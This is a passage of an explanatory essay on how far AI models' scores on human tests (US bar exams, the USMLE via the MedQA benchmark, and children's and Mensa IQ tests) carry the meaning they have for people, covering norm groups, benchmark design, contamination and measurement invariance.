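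Errors of that size are quite plausible, because trained lawyers can disagree by much more. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), five graders marked answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro and by a person to three written papers from an Indian legal exam. All five gave the person the higher total, but the gap ranged from 9 marks to 50. On India's multiple-choice legal exams, Gemini beat the top human scores. Marking by a language model would be cheaper, but *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a study based on a Polish legal exam, concludes that models cannot reliably grade legal reasoning on their own.

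### What the exam leaves out

The performance tasks come closest to a lawyer's job, but they start after much of the work is done. Candidates receive a file with the facts of the case and a library with all the law they need, so they don't have to question a client who withholds something embarrassing, track down a missing document, or search for cases and check that they are still good law. The essays use general legal rules instead of the law of any particular state, as The Bar Examiner's *What Is the UBE?* explains.

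A model that passes the bar exam has met only the last of several requirements that human candidates meet. The typical candidate has spent at least seven years in higher education, including law school, and has had some chance to learn what the exam omits. Davis makes a similar point about chemistry students, who can be assumed to know that liquids spill.

Bar exam questions also give candidates a good deal of guidance about what to look for. In *Rethinking Generative AI's Performance on the Bar Exam*, Barros, Moore and Barros-King compared GPT-4's answers to bar questions with its answers to a law school property exam, which gave a set of facts and asked only for the legal issues. In one question, Beth sells her land to Carl, and the deed reserves a right for her neighbour Abe to use a driveway across it. Most American states don't let a seller reserve such a right for a third person. GPT-4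 listed general points about driveways and deeds but missed this rule, even when the researchers asked specifically whether Abe's right was valid. When they named the rule, GPT-4 explained it well but still wrongly concluded that Abe's right was valid.

Barros and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's pass owed a lot to the way bar questions are written. In tests they ran in August 2024, GPT-4 had trouble recognizing which legal problem it was facing, a skill that Barros, a law school dean, and his co-authors consider central to legal work. A year later, they found that GPT-5 did well on some of the same tasks, so the weakness was partly temporary. Even so, GPT-4 had passed the bar exam while it still had this weakness, so its pass did not show that it had the skill. The study was small, with one essay exam and 98 multiple-choice questions from a single course.

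Some lawyers took GPT-4's pass as evidence against the exam. The legal news site Above the Law ran the story under a headline hoping that the result would "finally kill the bar exam" (*New GPT-4 Passes All Sections Of The Uniform Bar Exam*, 2023). *Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, was more measured. It called the performance impressive but thought that one pass gave little insight into how the model would handle real legal problems. (Whether a licensing score predicts how well a model helps real users is a question that researchers have studied more directly in medicine.)

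### Newer models and realistic legal work

Newer models do much better on the multiple-choice part. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (March 2026) reported that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered between 88.5% and 93.5% of 200 questions correctly. Descrybe sells a competing legal system, so it had no incentive to overstate their scores.

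Results on Japan's bar exam show how a single run can mislead. On the multiple-choice part in 2026, all candidates averaged 118.1 points out of 175 and successful candidates averaged 126.2. In *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), four runs of the same system on the same exam paper differed by 10 to 16 points, more than the 8.1 points between those averages. The same system could therefore score below the average candidate on one run and above the average successful candidate on the next. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) reports the first system to pass under the original format and scoring, but that system took only the multiple-choice part, not the whole exam as the title suggests.

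Progress on law school exams may have slowed. Professors at the University of Maryland graded OpenAI's o3 on the same curve as their students and gave it marks from A+ to B. When they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5, it did no better and perhaps slightly worse (ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*). A grade on a curve, like a percentile, is relative to a norm group, here one class of students. A model that already gets an A+ in a course cannot improve its grade there.

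Benchmarks of realistic legal tasks don't score models against a norm group, but their scores depend heavily on the scoring rule. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, built one with more than 1,200 tasks and about 75,000 marking criteria, or roughly 60 per task. A task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion. *Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark Results* (Blockchain News, 2026) reported that the best model in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 7.1% of the tasks. In August, *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 86.9% on the same benchmark for the slightly newer Opus 4.8.

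Most of that difference probably comes from the scoring, if the second figure is the average share of criteria met. A model with a 96% chance of meeting each criterion would meet all 60 only about 9% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. A firm that wants to send out work without review needs something like the strict score, while a lawyer who will correct a draft anyway may care more about the average.

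Mercor's *Best AI models for Big Law associates* (2026) averages scores across 100 tasks of the kind that junior lawyers do at large firms. Claude Fable 5.1 led in September 2026 with 78.7%, only about two points ahead of GPT-5, which was a year older. By this measure, models have improved slowly and still have room to improve, which they no longer have on the multiple-choice bar questions.

### The NextGen exam

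The profession has begun to replace the exam that GPT-4 passed. NCBE designed the NextGen Uniform Bar Exam to rely less on memorization and more on skills that lawyers use in practice (Gayle and Acosta, 2026), so NCBE agrees with the critics to some extent. In March 2026, NCBE (2026) said that 48 jurisdictions planned to adopt the new exam, and the first candidates took it in July.

When the NextGen UBE began, connection problems affected three of the ten jurisdictions, and Washington State had to cancel its exam (ABA Journal, *Washington calls off bar exam after NextGen UBE has tech issues*). The state held another exam in September for 171 candidates and offered others admission without an exam (Hill, 2026, *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*).

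The old percentile charts are useless for testing a model on the new exam because they describe people who took a different test. NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) reports that 2,640 people completed the first sitting, while 44,472 took the old multiple-choice part that month. A percentile based on those 2,640 would depend on which few jurisdictions went first. Whether a model reaches a state's pass mark doesn't depend on who else took the exam, but its written answers would still need markers trained to the same standard as those who mark the human candidates.

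## The US medical licensing exam: whether a pass predicts useful advice

Doctors must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) to practise medicine in the United States. It has three parts, called steps. The last is for physicians who are about to take independent responsibility for general medical care, according to USMLE's *Step 3 Exam Content*.

Most of the multiple-choice questions begin with a vignette, a short description of one patient, followed by a question and four or more options. Several options may be partly right, but USMLE's *Step 1 Test Question Formats* tells candidates that there is "only ONE BEST answer". In its sample question, a cyclist has lost a lot of blood after a car hit her, and the candidate must work out how her circulation differs from a healthy person's.

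AI researchers mostly use a benchmark called MedQA, so a model that "passed the USMLE" has often only answered MedQA questions. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) compiled the benchmark from free online questions and described it in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*. The English part has 12,723 questions, some from mock exams, and 1,273 of them are for testing. They randomly deleted one wrong option from each question to leave four, which raises the expected score for blind guessing from 20% to 25%.

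### From 37% to 97%

The best program that Jin and colleagues tried scored 36.7%. It searched 18 medical textbooks for relevant passages and used a language model to choose an option. A 2022 evaluation recorded a score of 60.2%, about the same as the human pass mark of 60%. In September 2026, *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal) tested fourteen models, and all of them passed. In October, *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues) recorded the highest score so far, 96.86%, by GPT-6.1 Sol on a low reasoning setting.

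Most of this progress had happened by the end of 2024. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, still ranked first with 96.52% when the testing company Vals AI retired its leaderboard because scores had stopped rising (Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026)). The latest score differs from o1's by about four of the test's 1,273 questions.

GPT-6.1 Sol got 40 questions wrong. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 test questions that may refer to a missing picture, so the model must have answered at least 68 of those correctly without one. The researchers didn't check which pictures were needed to answer the questions, and many probably weren't.

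These scores matter because people take them as evidence that a model can give safe and useful medical help. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models tested the models on benchmarks made from medical exams. A model that scores well gives useful help only if it can apply its knowledge to real cases and the person asking ends up with the right idea of what is wrong and what to do.

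### What the vignette does for the candidate

In one sample question that Jin and colleagues print, a 27-year-old man has had three days of pain when urinating. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but recently had unprotected sex with someone else on a trip. He has no sores. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture is negative. The answer is chlamydia, and the other options are lupus and the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and syphilis.

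Much of the diagnostic work is done before the candidate starts reading. Someone has asked the man about recent travel, he has disclosed the embarrassing details, and a doctor has examined him and ordered sensible tests. The vignette includes everything the candidate needs, along with a few distractions such as his mother's rheumatoid arthritis. The candidate also knows that one of the four listed answers is the best one. A doctor seeing this man would also have to consider gonorrhoea, which isn't listed.

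Alaa and colleagues compared the exam questions in MedQA with notes from a large academic hospital. The notes contained far more medical concepts, many of them irrelevant to the decision at hand. MedQA also had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment.

Nananukul and Kejriwal measured how much the list of answer options helps models. They gave fourteen models questions from MedQA and two similar benchmarks, both with and without the options. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the answers written without options matched the key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. The two MedGemma models, which Google had trained specifically for medicine, dropped the most.

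Lucky guesses explain only a small part of this. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. Its multiple-choice score is then

k + (1 − k)/4

A score of 82.3% gives a k of about 76%, so the models should have scored about 76% without the answer options. They scored 25 points lower.

Some of those 25 points must come from recognising the right answer or eliminating the wrong ones, which a doctor can't do without a list. But some questions also make little sense without their options. Another of Jin and colleagues' samples describes a man with signs of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and asks what is "most likely associated with the cause" of his symptoms. The answer is a mutation in the gene SOD1. Without the options, the reply "loss of motor neurons" would fit the diagnosis but probably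 get no credit.

Since the questions have been online for years, a model may also have memorized some of them. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question, which the strongest models did about a quarter of the time. They may have inferred the question rather than recalled it, because an option such as SOD1 suggests the topic. The models were still accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of their high scores.

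### Replacing the right answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether this was the correct answer to each altered question, and it was for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step. The table shows results for three of the models.

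| Model | Original questions | Right answer replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% (63 of 68) | 84% (57) | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% (65) | 79% (54) | 16 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% (55) | 43% (29) | 38 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o fell by between 26 and 37 points.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a case should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. They conclude that the models relied partly on familiar patterns of answers. The experiment changes the answer options but not the question, as did the tests that gave Aristo extra wrong options in school science.

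However, the new version is harder in a way that has little to do with medicine. A candidate can answer the original questions by picking the best option, even if it is only roughly right, but the new ones also require deciding whether the best remaining option is good enough to accept. The clinician rejected 32 of the 100 altered questions, presumably because one of the remaining options was still a reasonable answer. Doctors might also do worse on the new version, but none took it, so we don't know how much of the drop is specific to AI models.

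Still, the number of questions Llama answered correctly fell by nearly half, and awkward wording probably doesn't explain a drop that large. Much of its original score evidently depended on having the expected answer among the options.

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to reason at length before answering, had the smallest drops. The best current models also reason this way, so a repeat today would probably find smaller drops. The estimates are rough because the test had only 68 questions. The 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from about 3 to 19 points. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's results, models released as late as July 2026 still did much worse without a list of options.

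### Members of the public using a chatbot

A randomized study by Bean and colleagues (2025), *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, directly tested whether medical knowledge turns into useful advice. They gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, such as stay at home or call an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever source they liked.

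When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time and chose the right course of action 56% of the time. People using the same models did so at most 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group on either task.

So people who had access to a model that could nearly always name a relevant condition usually failed to name one themselves. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop largely to users who left out or misdescribed important information, which an exam vignette supplies to the candidate. The participants even had a written description to draw on, whereas a real patient first has to notice what matters. But the participants were only imagining the illness, and people in real pain might describe it more carefully or ask more questions.

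Poor communication can't explain all of the failures. Even when given the whole scenario, the models recommended the wrong course of action 44% of the time, and what to do is often the more important question for a patient. Bean and colleagues also found that neither medical benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the problems that real people had.

All three models date from 2024. Current models know more medicine, but that would not have helped much with naming conditions, because the three models were already close to the maximum when working alone. To do better, a newer model would have to be better at getting the facts from people and giving them clear advice.

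Breda and colleagues, most of them at Google, found evidence that the first of these is possible. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of an AI agent built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were about 28% more accurate on average. It made little difference whether the agent used the standard questions that doctors learn or generated its own.

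The researchers checked accuracy using people who reported what a doctor had diagnosed. In 517 of these cases, they also asked clinicians to suggest diagnoses from the transcripts. The agents' lists of five diagnoses contained the right one more often than the clinicians' lists did, but the clinicians could not question the patients themselves and had to rely on what the agents had asked.

These results don't overturn those of Bean and colleagues, who scored what the person concluded after the conversation. Breda and colleagues scored the agent's list of diagnoses, and a correct diagnosis in a list of five does not help someone who picks the wrong one or ignores the list. Every participant in the Fitbit study also used AI, so the study can't show whether AI helped them more than a search engine would have.

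*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) has the same limitation. The study was offered to 5,960 American adults in the Google Health app. People who used a structured agent to prepare for a doctor's appointment said more often that they felt prepared and knew what to ask than people who used a plain chatbot. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe. Both studies suggest that the design of the conversation, which MedQA doesn't test, matters a good deal.

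### Checking the benchmark against hospital records

Alaa and colleagues argue that researchers should treat a medical benchmark like a psychological test and check whether its scores predict anything outside the test. Medicine is a good place to start because hospitals already record what happened to real patients.

To show that such a check is feasible, they matched each MedQA question with ten hospital notes in which the doctor's assessment or plan mentioned the question's correct answer, a drug or diagnosis. They then tested seven models on both. Their main measure, α, is a model's accuracy on the hospital cases matched to questions it answered correctly. α was only slightly higher than the model's accuracy on all the hospital cases, so they concluded that a correct MedQA answer does not strongly predict a correct decision about a real patient.

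That comparison understates the link, because the accuracy on all cases already includes the cases that make up α. It is more informative to compare α with β, the accuracy on cases that match questions the model got wrong. If m is the MedQA score and r is the accuracy on all hospital cases, then

r = αm + β(1 − m)

so β can be worked out from their published figures, assuming that r covers the same set of cases.

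| Model | MedQA (m) | All hospital cases (r) | Matching a question it got right (α) | Matching a question it got wrong (β, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |

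Four of the seven models were at least twice as likely to succeed on a real case when they had answered a similar MedQA question correctly. MedQA therefore seems to give some indication of which topics a given model can handle. Even so, no model got more than 56% of the cases right on topics where it had answered the exam question correctly.

MedQA scores were a poor predictor of which model would do best on the hospital cases. Llama 3 did best despite having the second-lowest MedQA score, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was about −0.06. Seven models are far too few for a firm conclusion, and GPT-4's result is hard to interpret because it often gave no answer on the real notes. Alaa and colleagues also concede that two patients can share a diagnosis without being very similar. They present the experiment as a proof of concept, and all the models in it are now old.

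Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals test models on both public benchmarks and their own records, and publish only how well the two sets of results agree, so that patient data stays in the hospital. Others would rather drop fixed benchmarks and measure whether a model improves doctors' decisions, or test it in simulated conversations. Alaa and colleagues reply that few researchers can install a model in a hospital, and that a simulation is also a constructed test that needs validating. Bean and colleagues found evidence for the second point, since results with simulated patients did not predict results with real people.

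A defender of exam benchmarks can say that medical knowledge is necessary for useful advice, even if it isn't sufficient. A model that doesn't know what causes painful urination can't advise the man in the vignette, however well it conducts the conversation. On this view, a low MedQA score is a good reason not to use a model for medical advice.

This is reasonable, but it does not justify any particular cut-off. Llama 3 would have failed at the human pass mark of 60%, yet it did better on real cases than four models that passed or nearly passed. A filter is also of little use once every serious candidate passes it. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on a range of medical benchmarks, and they averaged 78% on MedQA but only 24% on the much harder MedXpertQA. A harder exam can separate strong models again, but someone would still have to show that its scores predict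 useful advice.

### What the scores predict for doctors

There is evidence that human doctors' USMLE scores predict what happens to their patients. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) studied 150,907 patients treated by 1,744 doctors in Pennsylvania hospitals for heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease. Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score was associated with 6% lower odds that a patient died in hospital (95% interval 1% to 11%), after adjusting for differences such as the patient's age and other illnesses. Norcini and colleagues found almost the same figure in an earlier analysis of the same data.

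The effect is small for any one patient. About 2.7% of the patients died, and 6% lower odds would reduce that to about 2.5%, which is between one and two fewer deaths per thousand patients. Differences between doctors accounted for about 5% of the variation in the risk of death, and differences between hospitals for 12%. Most of the researchers work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam, so they have an interest in the result.

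Other evidence supports this. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* reports that in 2014, Norcini and colleagues found that patients of foreign-trained doctors with lower USMLE scores were more likely to die. The paper's own analysis linked poor results in British postgraduate exams to later disciplinary action.

These are all correlations, and doctors with high scores may differ in other ways, such as how hard they work. *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* objects that crediting a patient's survival to one doctor's exam score oversimplifies the work of a team, and cites a review that found little correlation between USMLE scores and supervisors' ratings. The Pennsylvania study also provides little evidence about the pass mark itself, because it compares licensed doctors with one another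 and could not include patients of people who failed and never practised.

Doctors, like law graduates, have years of training that their exam doesn't test, and this training may account for part of the link between their scores and patient outcomes. A model can score 97% without that training. Researchers also estimated the 6% from differences among human doctors, so the model's score lies outside the range of their data.

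The doctors in Pennsylvania could order tests, see the patient again the next day and ask a colleague, while the chatbots that Bean and colleagues tested had only the information that a member of the public chose to type.

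## Intelligence tests: whether a score keeps its meaning outside the human population

Intelligence tests depend on the human population even more than licensing exams do, because an IQ score only describes where someone stands among other people of the same age.

### From a raw score to an IQ

American schools mostly use the Wechsler tests when a child needs a full IQ test. The Wechsler Preschool and Primary Scale of Intelligence, for children from about four to seven, has 14 subtests in its third edition. A psychologist tests one child at a time and adds up the points on each subtest. This raw score means little by itself, so the psychologist converts it to a scaled score from 1 to 19, using a table for the child's age based on a norm group of about 1,700 children. Scaled scores have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 at every age.

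The psychologist then adds three verbal scaled scores together, and another table converts the total to a Verbal IQ with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. In effect,

IQ = 100 + 15z

where z is how many standard deviations the child's total is above or below the average for that age. An age equivalent uses the same data differently. It is the age at which an average child gets a given raw score, so a six-year-old who does as well as an average four-year-old has an age equivalent of four.

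Adding up subtest scores makes sense for children because the scores correlate. Children who know more words than others their age also tend to be better at explaining why people shake hands. Psychologists take this as a sign that both subtests draw on the same verbal ability. The total estimates that ability better than one subtest can, because a child's luck and particular gaps partly cancel out. If the scores were unrelated, their total would not measure any single ability.

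### ConceptNet takes a test for young children

In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues gave the verbal part of this test to ConceptNet 4, a database of everyday facts that MIT had collected from web users. Each fact, such as "a fawn is a deer", connects two concepts by one of about twenty relations. A companion program, AnalogySpace, compresses the database and scores possible answers.

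The test suited Ohlsson and colleagues' purpose because its questions for young children cover things that writers of exams for older pupils take for granted. The real questions are secret, so the researchers wrote similar ones to develop their method and to use as examples.

ConceptNet could not take the test as a child does, so the researchers wrote almost 500 lines of Python to turn each type of question into a query. Davis calls the result a "preprocessed form" of the test. For a "why" question, the code removed the word "why" and accepted only answers with one of seven relations, such as "causes" or "used for". Colour questions needed a special routine, because ConceptNet had been answering nearly all of them with "blue". The score therefore reflects both ConceptNet and this code. The researchers also tried Cyc, another large knowledge base, but could get it to answer only a few of their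 practice questions.

Ohlsson, a psychologist, scored the answers using the test's scoring guide. The table shows the results when only ConceptNet's top answer counted, scaled as they would be for a child who has just turned four.

| Subtest | Invented example | Raw score | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 20 | 10 |
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 20 | 13 |
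| Similarities | Pen and pencil are both ___ | 24 | 13 |
| Word Reasoning | You can see through it. It is square and you can open it. | 3 | 7 |
| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 2 | 7 |

ConceptNet's scores on Information, Vocabulary and Word Reasoning, the three subtests in the standard total, add up to 30. That gives a Verbal IQ of 100, the average for a four-year-old. The average of all five scaled scores is also 10, although ConceptNet scored 10 on only one of them. A child who scored 10 on all five would get the same IQ.

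The rules let an examiner choose other combinations of subtests, as long as they include at least two of the three standard ones. ConceptNet's best permitted set of three put it at the 79th percentile of four-year-olds and its worst at the 21st, which correspond to IQs of about 112 and 88. The researchers also had to choose an age for ConceptNet, since it has none of its own, and this choice mattered even more. With the same answers and the standard subtests, its IQ was 100 when scored as a four-year-old, 88 as a five-year-old and 72 as a seven-year-old.

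The scaled scores also make the weakest results look better than they were. ConceptNet got only two points on Comprehension, but this was just one standard deviation below average because children who have just turned four also get few points on it.

These percentiles also show roughly how closely the subtests are related in children. The best three scores add up to 36, six points above average, and the 79th percentile is about 0.8 standard deviations above average. One standard deviation of the total is therefore about 7.5 points. For three subtests with an average correlation r, it should be

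3√(3 + 6r)

which gives an r of about 0.5. With that correlation, a child who scored 13 on both Vocabulary and Similarities would be expected to get about 12 on Comprehension, and only about one such child in fifty would score as low as ConceptNet's 7.

However, that comparison uses the highest and lowest scores, chosen after the fact. On the same rough assumptions, perhaps a quarter of children would have a gap of six points among the five subtests. In UIC Today's *Computer smart as a 4-year-old*, Robert Sloan said that such variation in a child "might be a symptom that something was wrong". His remark seems a little strong for the scores in the table, but an earlier release of ConceptNet had scored 19 on Similarities, which would make the gap 12 points, and hardly any child would have a gap that large. The later release had only about 5% more concepts, yet its Similarities score was two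 standard deviations lower.

ConceptNet's wrong answers are better evidence that it was unlike a child. One question described an animal that lives in Africa, has a mane if it is male and is a big yellowish-brown cat. ConceptNet's top five answers were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. Its answer to why we wear sunscreen in summer was that sunscreen is used for a box. A four-year-old may not know the answer to either question but would be unlikely to answer "farm" when asked to name an animal.

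### The headline and the title

In 2013 the researchers presented this work as *Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System*. The University of Illinois at Chicago, where most of them worked, announced that computers were as smart as a four-year-old, but UIC Today ran the story as *Artificial intelligence no match for 4-year-old*. The same results can support either claim, since ConceptNet matched the average child overall but did badly on "why" questions.

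*Measuring an artificial intelligence system's performance on a Verbal IQ test* (Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues, 2017) is the journal version of a paper whose earlier title mentioned a four-year-old. Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues still reported that ConceptNet's score was average for a four-year-old, but wrote that the uneven subtest results and ordinary common sense strongly suggest that this does not show ConceptNet to have a four-year-old's verbal abilities. They recommended children's IQ tests as an objective way to compare AI systems. A 2015 preprint already had the new title, but The Independent still covered it under the headline *AI system found to be as clever as a young child*.

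Age equivalents are even more puzzling when compared across programs. In the 1960s, Thomas G. Evans wrote a program to answer visual analogy questions from an IQ test. Depending on the version, it scored from slightly below the median for ninth-graders to slightly above the median for twelfth-graders. If age equivalents meant the same for programs as for people, AI would have declined from a teenager's level to ConceptNet's four-year-old level in half a century. But Evans wrote his program for that one type of question, whereas ConceptNet's makers probably never thought about the Wechsler test.

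### Measurement invariance

A score has the same meaning in two groups only if people with the same ability answer in the same way, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists call this measurement invariance and write it as

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X stands for the answers, ξ (xi) for the ability and g for the group. F is the distribution of the answers, or how likely each possible result is. The equation means that once you know a candidate's ability, knowing the group doesn't help you predict the answers any better. The equation can fail to hold when pupils who are still learning English take a wordy mathematics test.

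To check for invariance, psychologists often use a factor model, which describes the score on an item or subtest as

X = α + λξ + ε

α is the expected score of someone with average ability (ξ = 0), λ (which psychologists call the factor loading) is how much the score rises with each unit of ability, and ε is everything else, such as luck or a fact the candidate happens to know. In the Wechsler test α is 10, and the correlation of about 0.5 implies a λ of roughly 2.2 if all the subtests are alike. A child one standard deviation above average in verbal ability would then score about 12 on each subtest.

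For a database, the loadings could be very different. Vocabulary is a good indicator of a child's verbal ability because children learn words by understanding what people say. A database can return a stored definition without any verbal ability, so its loading for Vocabulary might be close to zero.

Researchers estimate α and λ separately in each group and compare them. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the groups' scores aren't equivalent. A weaker standard requires only equal loadings (λ). ConceptNet's results can't show whether invariance holds, because ConceptNet is a single test-taker with one set of scores, and estimating a correlation requires many. School exams offer some evidence against invariance, since the questions that are hard for students are often not the ones that are hard for models.

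### The case against using human tests

In *Position* (2026, first posted in 2025), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. They compare an AI's score on a human test to the reading on a heart rate monitor attached to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead.

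Sühr and colleagues argue that test makers choose and calibrate items using the answers of a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. A language model doesn't belong to that population, so the loadings may not apply to it. The trait may not apply either, because psychologists defined it by observing how people differ from one another. Sühr and colleagues accept that no one can prove a model lacks personality or intelligence. Researchers can only check whether the theory behind a test explains models' answers as well as it explains people's. Until they do, the scores don't justify ascribing a human trait to a machine.

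They also think many studies are too easy to pass. On personality questionnaires scored from 1 to 5, people's averages are often near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample. Some items are reversed; for example, agreeing that you are quiet lowers your extraversion score. A model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on a normal item and 2 on a reversed one, which average to 3. Its score looks like an ordinary person's even though it has no consistent personality, and some models do tend to repeat one answer this way.

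This evidence doesn't transfer directly to ability tests, because puzzles, unlike questionnaires, have correct answers. A model that always picks the same one of six options will get only about a sixth of the puzzles right, so a high score is much harder to get by accident than an average result on a personality questionnaire. The robot arm is also a poor comparison here, because whether a solution is correct doesn't depend on who finds it.

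The need for invariance carries over to ability tests. Sühr and colleagues cite work by McCoy and colleagues showing that language models do better when the correct answer is a common string of text, though how common the text is should have little to do with the ability a test is meant to measure. They also argue that invariance may fail between models. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so a plain average counts law almost six times as much as chemistry. Extra training on law would raise a model's score, but it would be absurd to call the model more intelligent in general.

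Different benchmarks tend to rank models similarly, which resembles the correlation between children's scores on different subtests. Sühr and colleagues argue that the similar rankings may simply reflect the models' size and the amount of data they were trained on.

### How a model got an IQ of 151

In September 2026, NetEase's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each had an IQ of 151, higher than that of 99.97% of people. The scores came from TrackingAI, a site run by the journalist Maxim Lott, which gives models an online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs.

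Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* has 35 puzzles and a time limit of 25 minutes. Each puzzle shows a grid of nine boxes, one of them empty, and the candidate picks one of six shapes to complete the pattern. The site reports scores only from 85 to 145 and warns that the test is no substitute for a professional one.

Lott got to 151 by extending the scale. In *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), he explained that each question near the bottom of the scale was worth three points, so he used the same rate to score models below 85. TrackingAI now does this at the top as well. The published figures all fit one formula, where n is the number of correct answers:

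IQ = 46 + 3n

Thirteen correct answers give 85 and all 35 give 151. Random guessing would get about 5.8 right, which gives Lott's figure of 63.5.

Mensa Norway would report 145 for either 33 or 35 correct answers. The six points from 145 to 151 are therefore an extrapolation, and so is the 99.97%, which comes from the normal curve rather than a count of people. On that curve, about one person in 740 scores above 145 and one in 3,000 above 151, so two more correct answers make the models look four times as rare. News reports often don't mention the extrapolation. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* stated that the model had a higher IQ than 99.96% of humans, although it also mentioned several limits of such tests.

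Some models on the site don't take the same test as people. GPT-6 Astra worked from the images, but others receive written descriptions. Lott wrote these in 2024 because he noticed that ChatGPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly about a shape it had misread. He tried to describe each puzzle precisely enough for a clever blind person to draw it. ChatGPT-4 had failed the visual version, but with the descriptions it averaged 13 correct answers, an IQ of 85. This is a sensible way to separate reasoning from vision, but Mensa Norway's scale is based on the scores of people who had to see the patterns for themselves.

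The puzzles have also been online for years, so TrackingAI keeps a second set private to reduce the risk of contamination. GPT-4o scored 95 on the public test but 64 on the private one, about the level of guessing on Lott's scale, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 136 on the private set in July 2026, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), and 145 on the public test in September. The private set is supposed to be harder, so contamination may explain only part of either gap. A high private score is good evidence that the model can solve new puzzles of this kind.

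Fable 5.1 and Astra solved all 35 puzzles in each of their last seven attempts, so the claim that they can solve these puzzles is well supported. But repeating the same puzzles doesn't make the sample larger than 35, and the 95% Wilson interval for a perfect score on 35 puzzles runs from 90% to 100%.

Saying that a model has an IQ of 151 is a much larger claim than reporting its score on a set of puzzles. People's scores on such puzzles are interesting because they correlate with scores on many other mental tasks. Anyone who gives a model an IQ implies that the model's scores do too.

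One result on TrackingAI gives that claim some support. The puzzles get harder for people as the test goes on. Almost every model solved the first ten, but only five solved the last one and two solved number 33. The order of difficulty is therefore roughly similar for models and people on this test, which is one requirement of invariance.

Results across different tests are less encouraging. Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered* describes how a Finnish psychologist gave ChatGPT verbal questions in 2023 from the adult Wechsler test, which has six verbal and five nonverbal subtests. ChatGPT got a verbal IQ of 155 but failed a riddle asking for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children. The psychologist couldn't give it the nonverbal part because, he said, it had no eyes, ears or hands. A year later, ChatGPT-4 scored 85 on Lott's pattern puzzles,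 even with the descriptions. If verbal and pattern scores correlate at 0.5 in people, a gap of 70 points is nearly five standard deviations, which practically no one would have. The two scores came from different versions of ChatGPT, but the later version was probably no worse at verbal questions.

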